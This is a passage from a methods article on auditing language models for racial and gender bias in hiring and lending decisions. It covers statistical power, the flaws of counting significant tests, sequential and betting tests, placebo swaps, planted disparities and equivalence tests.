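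Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, so a difference had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant, but earlier research on births suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant results from a survey of this size would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

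The sample of nearly 3,000 people sounds large, but even experts overestimate statistical power. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) examined 16,649 published tests, using the average effect in each area of research as a stand-in for the true one. Only about a fifth of the tests had at least 50% power, while the 131 research methods specialists they surveyed had guessed 66% on average. Of the significant results, 15% had the opposite sign to the average effect in their area, and those with the right sign were typically three times too large. Some of this error arises because researchers leave non-significant results unpublished, a problem an auditor can avoid by reporting every test.

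*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a response to Gelman and Carlin, argues that these error rates don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends other measures. One is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could have been significant, like the 3.2 points above. An auditor can calculate it without guessing the true gap. Readers who see that no observed gap below 3 points could have been significant will know to distrust the gaps that were significant.

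### Vote counting in research reviews

People who review medical and psychological research have dealt with the same kind of count for decades. In a conventional vote count, the reviewer sorts studies by whether their result is significantly positive, significantly negative or neither, and takes the largest category as the overall finding. In *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, Bushman and Wang (2009) agree with other researchers who call this method crude, flawed and worthless.

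*Why vote-counting is bad* describes three imaginary studies of whether ibuprofen reduces symptoms of depression. All three find a benefit of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but only the largest study's result is significant. Counting each study as a vote gives two to one for no effect, even though the second and third studies agree with the first and should make a reader more confident that the drug works.

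Hedges and Olkin (1980), in *Vote-counting methods in research synthesis*, showed that adding studies can make vote counting worse. If each study has low power, the chance that the vote detects a real effect falls towards zero as studies accumulate. Song and Tseng explain that this happens because the percentage of significant studies converges on the power of a single study. If that power is below the percentage the vote requires, the vote is eventually certain to miss the effect.

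In the example with 500 pairs per test, each test has 46% power. Suppose a reader will conclude that the system is biased only if more than half of the tests are significant. The expected share is below half, so adding tests makes a majority less likely. The probability of a majority is 40% with nine tests, 34% with 27, 21% with 101 and less than 1% with 1,001. The system has a 2-point gap in every occupation, but a reader of the largest audit, which has more than half a million pairs, will almost certainly call it fair. If each test had 80% power, adding tests would make a majority more likely, and 27 tests would produce one more than 99.9% of the time.

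In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable". They add that reviewers often do it without noticing, by writing phrases such as "most studies found" or "3 of 10 studies showed improvement". Writing in an audit that most models showed no significant bias is also vote counting.

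Reviewers sometimes have reason to count significant results, because older studies may report only whether a result was significant. Bushman and Wang would allow their improved forms of vote counting for such studies, but recommend using the effect size wherever it is available. It is always available to an auditor, because the counts of discordant pairs used in each test also give its gap and standard error. The auditor can therefore pool the gaps instead of counting significant tests.

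### When the samples are very large

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. A gap one-tenth the size needs 100 times as many pairs for the same power, so a system with a 0.2-point gap in every occupation would have an expected share of 96% with 200,000 pairs per test, whereas the system with a 2-point gap had a share of 26% with 250 pairs per test. Ranking the two systems by their published percentages would make the one with the smaller gap look more biased, although Black applicants lose ten times as many favourable decisions because of the other system's bias.

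Viechtbauer's lecture slides, *An introduction to meta-analysis*, describe a test of significance as the size of the effect multiplied by the size of the study. Audits of human employers rarely had enough applications to make very small gaps significant. With a language model, many auditors can afford 200,000 pairs per test, and few systems are likely to have gaps of exactly zero. An auditor with a large enough budget could therefore get significant results in nearly 100% of tests on almost any system.

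A gap of 0.2 percentage points may still matter. If a system screens five million applicants from each group, one group receives 10,000 fewer favourable decisions. But that argument depends on the size of the gap and the number of applicants, and the share of significant tests doesn't measure either.

### When a count is informative

A count of significant tests is a reasonable guide to how common a bias is if every test has high power to detect the smallest gap that matters. In the running example, 99% power for a 2-point gap takes about 2,650 pairs per test. If 60% of such tests were significant and every real gap were at least 2 points, the formula would give π as (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.99 − 0.05), or 59%. Real systems will also have some smaller gaps, and a test of this size would detect a 1-point gap 57% of the time, so the count would include some gaps too small to matter. The auditor can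 largely remove this problem by testing whether each gap is larger than a chosen minimum instead of whether it differs from zero, which is another recommendation of *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*. The auditor would then need enough pairs for high power to detect gaps that exceed the minimum by a stated amount.

An auditor who compares two systems by their shares of significant tests needs power to be equally high for both. Using the same number of pairs doesn't guarantee this. With 2,000 pairs and a 1-point gap, a test would have 84% power for a model with Gemma-4-31B's share of discordant pairs, but only 21% for one with Llama-3.1-8B's. The model that changed its answers more often would appear much less biased, although the gap was the same. Tests with different sample sizes within one audit, like those of Wilson and Caliskan, cause the same problem.

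A reviewer can avoid the significance threshold by counting how many results favour each side, whatever their size or p-value, and applying a sign test to the split. McKenzie and Brennan accept this method when better data are missing. In the running example with 250 pairs per test, only about seven of the 27 tests would be significant, but about 24 would favour White names. A split of 20 to 7 is enough for a p-value below 0.05, so this method would nearly always detect the bias.

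That calculation assumes the tests are independent, but they are not if all 27 use the same names. Counting directions also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, and it can miss gaps that vary widely. *Vote Counting Is Dead (Except When It Isn't)*, an article about reviews of ecological research, simulated 30 small studies whose true effects were positive on average but differed widely. Eighteen estimates were positive and 12 were negative, a split with a p-value of 0.36, and only eight of the 30 were significant. A reviewer could truthfully have written either that most studies found a positive effect or that most found no significant effect.

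## Fixing the sample in advance or adding pairs in stages

Gao and colleagues gave every model 24,024 pairs. About 1,010 would have given 80% power to detect GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points, so most of that model's pairs weren't needed for the test itself. The result for Llama-3.3-70B was not significant, and if its true gap is the 0.16 points they observed, 80% power would take about 111,000 pairs. Auditors can't know these figures beforehand. Because model calls are cheap, it is natural to run some pairs, look at the results, and add more wherever the answer is still unclear, but this works only with a test designed for adding pairs in stages.

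### Why an ordinary test breaks

Suppose the auditor with the 9 to 3 split, whose exact p-value was 0.146, keeps adding pairs, and the next three discordant pairs all favour the White name. The split is now 12 to 3, and the p-value is 0.035. An even-handed model would produce such a run of three one time in eight, and if it doesn't, the auditor can keep adding pairs and wait for another run. The calculation of 0.035 assumes that the auditor planned from the start to stop at 15 discordant pairs.

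Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this problem in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one significant result when no difference exists and researchers test at 0.05 after each equal batch of data:

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

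With endless looks, the false-positive rate reaches 100%. These figures are for measurements that follow a bell curve. Statistics in Seattle's blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated coin tosses, which are equivalent to discordant pairs when a model is even-handed. Running the exact test after every toss gave a false-positive rate of about 17% by 50 tosses and 23% by 100.

In an audit of 27 tests on an even-handed system, five looks at each would raise the expected number of significant results from 1.35 to nearly four.

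### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

Clinical trials have long had this problem, because doctors want to stop a trial early if one treatment is clearly better. The usual solution is a group-sequential design, which fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a stricter significance threshold at each look. McPherson published a simple table of these thresholds for doctors in 1974. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, using a threshold of 0.0107 at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

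*Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, compares several sets of thresholds for five looks. The two best known are:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |

Dividing 0.05 by five would give 0.01, which is stricter than necessary because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones.

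Pocock's thresholds make early stopping easier, but the audit has to be larger if it runs to the end. The chapter gives worked designs with three looks and 90% power. Applied to a 2-point gap with 5.8% of pairs discordant, they give:

| Design | Maximum pairs | Average pairs, 2-point gap | Average pairs, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 1,520 | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| Pocock, three looks | 1,750 | 1,090 | 1,730 |
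| O'Brien–Fleming, three looks | 1,540 | 1,210 | 1,540 |

For most audits, O'Brien–Fleming is the better choice. It needs a fifth fewer pairs on average when the gap exists, and it raises the maximum by only about 20 pairs. However, the first look can have too few discordant pairs to reach significance. With five looks spread over 1,140 pairs, the auditor would have about 13 discordant pairs at the first look. Even a 13 to 0 split has an exact p-value of 0.0002, far above the threshold of 0.000005.

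An auditor who can't decide in advance when to check the results can use an error-spending function, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983. It sets how much of the 5% false-positive risk the auditor may have used once a given fraction of the data is in. Software such as SAS's SEQDESIGN procedure calculates the threshold for each check.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets an auditor check the results after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 68.3% of the discordant pairs favoured the White name, so an auditor might test a share of 50% against one of 68.3%.

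The auditor starts with a ratio of 1. A discordant pair that favours the White name is 0.683/0.5 = 1.37 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the auditor multiplies the ratio by that amount. A pair that favours the Black name multiplies it by 0.317/0.5 = 0.63. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the auditor stops and reports a gap when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, or no gap when it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

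By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs an average of 28 discordant pairs if the true split is 68.3% in favour of White names, and 18 if the split is even. The real averages are a few pairs higher because the likelihood ratio usually overshoots the boundary instead of landing exactly on it. A one-sided test for a preference for White names, with the sample size fixed in advance, would need about 45 discordant pairs for the same power.

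The test never became popular in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because it can go on indefinitely when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. That risk is modest in this example, because the test needs an average of around 30 discordant pairs even at the worst split, about 59 to 41. But an individual run has no upper limit on the number of pairs, so the auditor should set one.

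Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used Wald's boundaries to audit models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their test asked whether the gap between men and women exceeded a tolerance of 5 points, with a limit of 4,000 queries. It compared different men and women, so it had no pairs. They ran each audit 20 times:

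| True gap (points) | Average queries | Found the violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

A fixed test that used every available query found the violation every time in all three cases. The last row compares only people who actually earned more than $50,000, so fewer queries were available. Sequential testing used 95% fewer queries than the fixed test when the gap was far above the tolerance, but it was a poor substitute when the gap was close to the tolerance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their boundaries guarantee the stated error rates, because each of their hypotheses covers a range of gaps instead of one value.

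### Betting on discordant pairs

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, introduced a more flexible method to fairness audits. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence of unfairness. In a name-swap audit it works like this:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
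2. Before each pair, choose a stake λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, using only the results so far.
3. If only the White name gets a yes, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ. If only the Black name does, multiply it by 1 − λ. If both names get the same decision, leave it alone.
4. Stop and report a significant preference for White names if the wealth ever reaches 20.

The threshold of 20 is 1 divided by the false-positive rate of 0.05. Suppose 1,000 auditors each test an even-handed model and stop if their wealth reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so their average wealth stays at about 1 and their total at about 1,000. That is enough for at most about 50 of them, or 5%, to reach 20. This is true however often they check their results and whatever makes them stop, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. They call the wealth an e-value.

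With λ = 0.37, if four discordant pairs favour the White, White, Black and White names in turn, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.37, 1.88, 1.18 and then 1.62. A 9 to 3 split in favour of the White name gives a wealth of 4.3. A 10 to 2 split gives 9.2, well short of the 20 needed for significance, although it would be significant in an ordinary exact test. Even if every discordant pair favours the White name, the auditor needs ten of them to reach 20.

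The stake that makes wealth grow fastest is the share of discordant pairs favouring White names minus the share favouring Black names. For a 68.3% split this is about 0.37, so the multipliers are the same as in Wald's test. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that Wald's test without its lower boundary is a betting test of this kind. The average growth per discordant pair, on a log scale, is

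0.683 × ln(1.37) + 0.317 × ln(0.63) = 0.068

Reaching 20 therefore takes about ln(20)/0.068 = 44 discordant pairs on average, or roughly 750 pairs if 5.8% are discordant. The true average number of discordant pairs is about two higher because the last bet usually overshoots 20.

This version can only detect a preference for White names. To detect a preference in either direction, an auditor can split the starting wealth between two opposite bets. One of the bets then has to multiply its share by 40, which takes about 54 discordant pairs, or about 930 pairs in total. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand financial charts, uses a mirrored bet like this and notes that leaving both thresholds at 1/α, here 20, doubles the permitted error rate to 10%.

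A badly chosen stake can greatly increase the number of pairs needed. If the true split is 60 to 40, a stake of 0.37 needs more than 700 discordant pairs on average, compared with about 150 for the ideal stake of 0.2. If the split is closer to even than about 59 to 41, a bettor who stakes 0.37 tends to lose money even though the bias is real. Chugg and colleagues avoid guessing by starting with a stake of zero and updating it after every result, within limits of −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet on the other group, so their test can detect bias in either direction with a threshold of 20.

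They compared their betting method with ordinary permutation tests, repeated after every batch of data, on credit, census and health insurance records. Repeating the test without a correction greatly increased the false-positive rate. Halving the significance threshold for each new batch fixed that, but usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. Their method also remains valid if the model changes during the audit, which matters because providers may update commercial models without notice.

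### Later work on betting tests

A betting test can also be resumed after it has stopped. If one auditor's budget runs out when the test's wealth is 6, another auditor can continue from 6 with new pairs, and the test will reach the threshold if those pairs multiply the wealth by 3.4. Brannath and Fischer call this optional continuation. Adding pairs to an ordinary test after a non-significant result would inflate the error rate, as described above.

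An audit with many tests can check whether any of them has a gap. Chugg and colleagues did this by raising the threshold for each test, which for 27 tests would be 27 × 20 = 540. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, combine the tests' wealth instead, by averaging or multiplying it. Multiplying was fastest in simulations where three quarters of the tests had a real effect, and very slow where few did, so they recommend putting half the starting wealth on each method. Multiplying requires the tests to be independent, so averaging is the safe choice if they share names. Either way, a significant result means only that at least one test has a gap.

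The methods in two other 2026 papers, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, let the researcher choose which items to test next. An auditor could use them to focus on borderline résumés, where discordant pairs are probably more common. The auditor would have to weight the results to correct for that choice, and the stakes have to be smaller when some résumés have a very small chance of selection.

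### What flexibility costs

A betting test has less power than a fixed test with the same maximum number of pairs. With 1,010 pairs, a fixed test has 80% power to detect GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. A two-sided betting test with the best possible stake would detect it about 65% of the time within 1,010 pairs, and would need a maximum of nearly 1,400 pairs to reach 80% power.

Part of the reason is that betting tests often produce fewer false positives than their set limit allows. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a service that resells access to language models had secretly substituted a different model. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, the betting test wrongly flagged honest services 0.45% of the time, and Wald's test did so 2.35% of the time.

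Chugg and colleagues recover some power by adding a random draw when the budget runs out. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and reports a significant result if the wealth is at least 20 times that number, so a final wealth of 5 has a 25% chance of being reported as significant. This step is valid if the auditor takes it only once, but a company accused of discrimination because of a random draw could reasonably object.

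Adding pairs in stages saves the most pairs when the real gap is bigger than the smallest one that matters. An auditor who plans a fixed test for a 1-point gap, with 5.8% of pairs discordant, needs 4,550 pairs. If the gap turns out to be 2 points, a betting test with a well-chosen stake would need about 1,050 pairs on average.

Early stopping also exaggerates the gap. If a betting test stops after ten discordant pairs in a row favour the White name, it will have used about 170 pairs. The observed gap will then be nearly 6 percentage points, when the true gap may be 2. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports simulated trials with up to ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35. The average estimate was 0.53 among significant trials and 0.45 among all trials. Averaging all tests, significant or not, therefore doesn't remove the exaggeration when tests can stop early, as it does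 when sample sizes are fixed.

Turner and Grünwald (2022), in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, provide confidence intervals for the difference between two groups that remain valid no matter when the auditor stops collecting data. A simpler option for an AI audit is to run a new batch of fixed size after the test ends and estimate the gap from that batch alone.

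### When to give up

If a system has no gap, at least 95% of betting tests will never reach the threshold, so the auditor needs a rule for stopping without a result. The simplest rule is a maximum number of pairs, based on the smallest gap that matters. The auditor can also stop sooner if the test is unlikely to reach significance given the data so far. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes using this probability, called conditional power, to decide when to stop. Giving up early can't increase false positives, because it only removes opportunities to reject the null hypothesis.

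Neither rule shows that the system is fair. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) run a second bet alongside the first, against the claim that the auditor's search will find a group for which the system performs badly. If the second bet succeeds, the system has passed that particular audit. A name-swap auditor could similarly bet against the claim that the gap is at least 2 points.

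If pairs can be added without limit, a betting test will eventually detect any real gap, however small. An auditor who wants to ignore trivial gaps can use a version from Chugg and colleagues that subtracts a tolerance from every difference before betting. This version is slow when the gap is close to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, detecting a 2-point gap takes roughly four times as many pairs as it would with no tolerance.

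### More calls do not add names or résumés

Running each test until it reaches a result makes the clustering problem worse. A test that treats every call as new evidence will eventually detect any chance difference between the two lists of names, even if race has no effect.

For a claim about groups, each bet has to use a new pair of names. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* likewise bets on the average result from each independent block of data instead of on the related pairs within each block. But wealth grows very slowly when the average gap is a few points. If the average gap is 2 points and the stake is at most 0.5, each bet adds no more than about 1%, so wealth takes at least 300 pairs of names to reach 20. The auditor can instead bet on which name in each new pair gets more favourable decisions. If the White name does better in 68% of the pairs, the test needs about 45 pairs of names,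 however many résumés the auditor runs under each name.

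## Using controls and interpreting tests that find no difference

An auditor can run a test on names from only one group to check whether chance differences between names are showing up as a group difference. Other controls show whether the test can detect a gap of known size, and whether the order of the candidates or the form of the question produced the result. These controls matter most when an audit finds no difference, because a test that can't detect a gap gives the same result as a test of a fair system.

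### Placebo swaps

A placebo swap replaces a name with another from the same group, such as Emily with Anne. The auditor analyses the results exactly as in the real audit. Because the group doesn't change, every significant result is a false positive. About 5% of placebo tests should be significant at a threshold of 0.05. A much higher share means that the p-values in the real audit are too small.

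This check often needs no new calls. In the earlier example with ten White names and 1,000 calls per name, the auditor can divide the names into two groups of five in 126 ways and test each division. A test that treats the calls as independent would be significant in roughly 55% of the divisions, while a t-test on the names' averages would be significant in about 5%.

An auditor who plans 27 tests can also run 27 placebo tests of the same size. One or two should be significant by chance. If the tests are independent and work as intended, four or more will be significant only about 4% of the time. An auditor who gets four or more therefore has reason to look for clustering or a mistake in the analysis.

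Running the same name twice is a weaker control. *Bias in the Tails* used it to measure random variation in AI-written résumé summaries. Two summaries of a résumé shared slightly fewer words when the name changed than when the model ran again with the same name. The name therefore affected the wording, but the group it signals may not have, because a change within one group, such as from Emily to Anne, might have altered the wording just as much.

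*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared swaps between White and Black names with swaps between names from the same racial group, measuring how each changed models' internal activity. The White–Black swaps changed it much more. The researchers could also use the White–Black difference in activity to turn a model's approvals into denials, but the differences within a group were far less effective.

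### Planted disparities

A planted disparity is a gap of known size that the auditor adds to the results. Suppose an audit has 1,000 pairs, and the 58 discordant ones split evenly, 29 to 29. To plant a 2-point gap, the auditor picks 20 pairs in which both names got a yes and changes the Black name's decision to a no. The split becomes 49 to 29, and McNemar's formula gives z = 20/√78 = 2.26, which is significant. A planted 1-point gap makes the split 39 to 29 and gives z = 1.21, so the test misses it. To estimate the test's power, the auditor repeats the planting and the test a few hundred times, resampling the pairs each time.

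*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) checked for both false positives and missed differences in a different kind of bias audit, which compared ten models' preference for stereotyped sentences in English and seven other languages. Preference was scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no preference. As a placebo, Kumar reworded the English sentences without changing their meaning, and none of 30 comparisons was significant. Kumar then planted shifts of three sizes, 200 times each. The test detected 94% of the shifts of 0.06, 70% of those of 0.04 and 19% of those of 0.02. The average differences between English and the other languages were only 0.007 to 0.030, so the test would often have missed differences of the size Kumar was studying.

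Kumar also describes three programming errors that erased real differences without warning and made every gap between languages look like noise. A planted gap can expose such an error only if the auditor adds it before the faulty step, so it is better to plant it in the system's raw answers than in the final table of results.

Neither method shows whether the system's decisions could have changed. To check that, the auditor has to change the documents. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted every version every time. An audit that recorded only yes-or-no decisions on this résumé would find no gap even if the model penalised a name as heavily as the three missing qualifications. Borderline documents are more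 useful because a small penalty can change the decision.

Auditors can also include a system that is likely to show the bias. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten recent models. Two well-known tests that ask about stereotypes directly found almost nothing, because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". When the researchers added six older or smaller models, the share of one test's variance that came from differences between models rose from 0.5% to 10.8%. The test could still detect differences, but there were almost none among the recent models. In a name-swap audit, GPT-3.5-turbo could be the added system, because it showed a 2.12-point gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

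### Position effects and forced choices

When a system compares candidates side by side, their order can affect the result. Suppose a model picks the first of two equal candidates 60% of the time. If the White name always comes first, White names will win 60% of the comparisons, even though race has no effect on the model's choices. Auditors prevent this by counterbalancing, which means putting each group in each position equally often. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) did so when it tested whether models prefer résumé summaries written by AI. With two candidates, the simplest method is to run each pair in both orders and combine the answers into one observation. If the White name wins both times, the pair favours the White name, and if each name wins once, the pair counts as a tie.

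The auditor can't correct for position by assuming that models favour the first candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first of four candidates gained 0.11 places in the ranking. But all four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. Two of the models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

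Forcing a model to choose can also make a tiny preference look large. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) studied résumés that had no names but included a short section on activities and interests that hinted at the applicant's ethnic background. They wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés and ran 41,717 paired comparisons with nine models. When the models had to pick a winner, other applicants won only 39% as often as those with an Anglo background, a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

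Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious and attribute it to position and to a preference for more complete résumés. But they showed the résumés in both orders, which should cancel a simple preference for the first one, so small differences in the text probably contributed too. When the models scored each résumé separately, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. A model that has to choose between résumés it scores at 80.1 and 80.0 may pick the higher-scoring one every time.

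The ratio is therefore poor evidence of a strong preference. But if an employer's software makes the model choose between two applicants, an audit of that software should also force a choice, with the order counterbalanced, because real applicants face the same choice. If a system can declare a tie, the audit should allow ties.

### Why six groups differ more than two runs

An audit with more than two groups needs a noise measurement with the same number of groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by correcting an error in its earlier draft. The benchmark has models judge job applicants, loan applications and emergency patients. Each profile appears under six names, one for each combination of two genders and three racial or ethnic groups (White, Black and Hispanic).

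The draft measured the range of the six scores for each profile, highest minus lowest, and averaged it over all profiles. Its measure of noise was the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The average range was about 2.4 times the noise, which the draft interpreted as a substantial disparity.

Nearly all of the apparent name effect came from comparing the range of six scores with the difference between two. The more scores an auditor draws, the further apart the highest and lowest tend to be. If repeated scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, two scores differ by 1.128 × 4 = 4.5 points on average, while the range of six scores averages 2.534 × 4 = 10.1 points. The average range of six is therefore 2.25 times the average difference between two, even if the names have no effect.

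Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each decision has a probability p of being a yes, the chance that k decisions are not all the same is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six decisions include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, 2.60 times as often.

| Groups compared | Inflation for scores | Inflation for decisions, 10% yes-rate |
|---|---|---|
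| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

Morla and colleagues fixed this by using repeated calls to estimate the range that six scores would have from noise alone. In one of their hiring tests, the six scores for a profile spanned 11.6 points out of 100 on average. This was 0.98 times the range expected from noise, though a spread that large could look like strong bias. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 were above the noise level under the old method and ten under the corrected one.

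A range can also miss a small but consistent bias, so the researchers ran a permutation test, which shuffles the six group labels within each profile. Shuffling can't change a profile's highest or lowest score, so the test compares the groups' average scores. After a correction for multiple tests, four of 34 results were significant, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and none of the four had a range clearly above the noise. The researchers measured noise by repeating the same name and used only five names per group, so they say they can't separate an effect of the group from an effect of the particular names.

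None of those four results was significant with the original 12 hiring profiles. They appeared when the researchers expanded the set to 24. The table shows the power to detect a shift in one group's scores, measured in standard deviations of the noise between repeated calls:

| Profiles | Calls per name and profile | Power, shift of 0.8 | Power, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
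| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |

The last row applies to lending and triage, where neither of the two models tested showed a significant difference. Those tests would probably have detected a shift of 0.8 but would have missed a shift of 0.5 about half the time. Detecting the smaller shift with 97% power takes about 50 profiles with two calls each or 36 with three, which is nearly the same number of calls. Morla and colleagues also had to correct their power figures. An earlier version understated power by about half because it assumed one call per name, although the test averages two or three.

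They also planted a 25-point penalty against Black women's names, and their software detected it. This shows that the software works, but the penalty was about ten times as large as the gaps they found in real models.

### An audit in which nothing was significant

Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 AgentFairBench profiles each from hiring, lending and medical triage to test whether the audit format can reverse the direction of bias, as *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had suggested. That study gave 14 models invented requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants. If the format can reverse the direction of bias, that could explain why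 earlier audits disagree.

They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The names came from a list of 40, with five for each combination of gender and four racial groups. Models rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. The ranking task had four versions, each with 150 sets per field:

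- One profile appeared under four names, one from each racial group.
- One profile appeared four times with names from the same group, differing only in a hobby or neighbourhood.
- Four profiles of different quality appeared under names from the four groups. Across all the sets, each group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.
- As a placebo, four profiles of different quality appeared under names from the same group.

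The models always gave four-way ties in the first two versions, so only the third could show a racial difference in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran included the placebo to estimate their false-positive rate but don't report it.

The audit had 36 planned comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names each against White names, and women's names against men's). None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, which the next section explains. In hiring, the gaps between Black and White applicants (positive figures favour Black applicants) were +0.047 rating points (95% interval +0.002 to +0.092), +0.03 ranking positions (−0.15 to +0.20) and −0.2 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions (−0.5 to +0.2).

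Some of these results are further from zero than others. In lending, Black applicants' ratings were 0.045 points higher, with an interval from +0.016 to +0.074. On its own, that result would have a p-value of about 0.002. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could see a small, consistent rating advantage in their data.

Their main test asked whether the Black–White gap differed between rating and ranking in hiring. The estimate was +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. This is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk found, so it can't settle the question. The planted disparities have the same limitation. The researchers added gaps of four sizes to the triage rankings:

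| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 | no |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 | yes |

The estimates followed the planted sizes fairly well, but only the two larger gaps were distinguishable from zero. The published ranking penalty was 0.067 positions, which is in the range the test missed.

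The audit also shows that the way an auditor assigns names can produce a false result. In a smaller experiment with reworded prompts, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. The schedule had accidentally given Black names weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original prompt, against 3.39 for those given White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. Auditors should therefore check that the documents assigned to each group have the same average quality, including in any subset they analyse separately.

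The paper's title says that the audit decides the verdict, but the evidence is modest. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, but the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that no gap exists, so it can never confirm that assumption. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a margin the auditor fixed in advance, so a significant result means that the gap is smaller than the margin. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking penalty that Lukk reported.

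Their first 150 hiring sets were too few to pass this test (p = 0.325), so they collected 600 more. The estimate from all 750 was +0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.0265. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Is the gap above −0.067? z = (0.008 + 0.067) / 0.0265 = 2.83, p = 0.002.
2. Is the gap below +0.067? z = (0.067 − 0.008) / 0.0265 = 2.23, p = 0.013.

Both one-sided tests have to be significant, so the p-value for the equivalence test is the larger of the two, 0.013. An auditor can reach the same conclusion with a 90% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. Here the interval runs from −0.036 to +0.052, entirely inside the margin. The end further from zero, 0.052, is the equivalence bound, the smallest margin at which the result would have passed the test.

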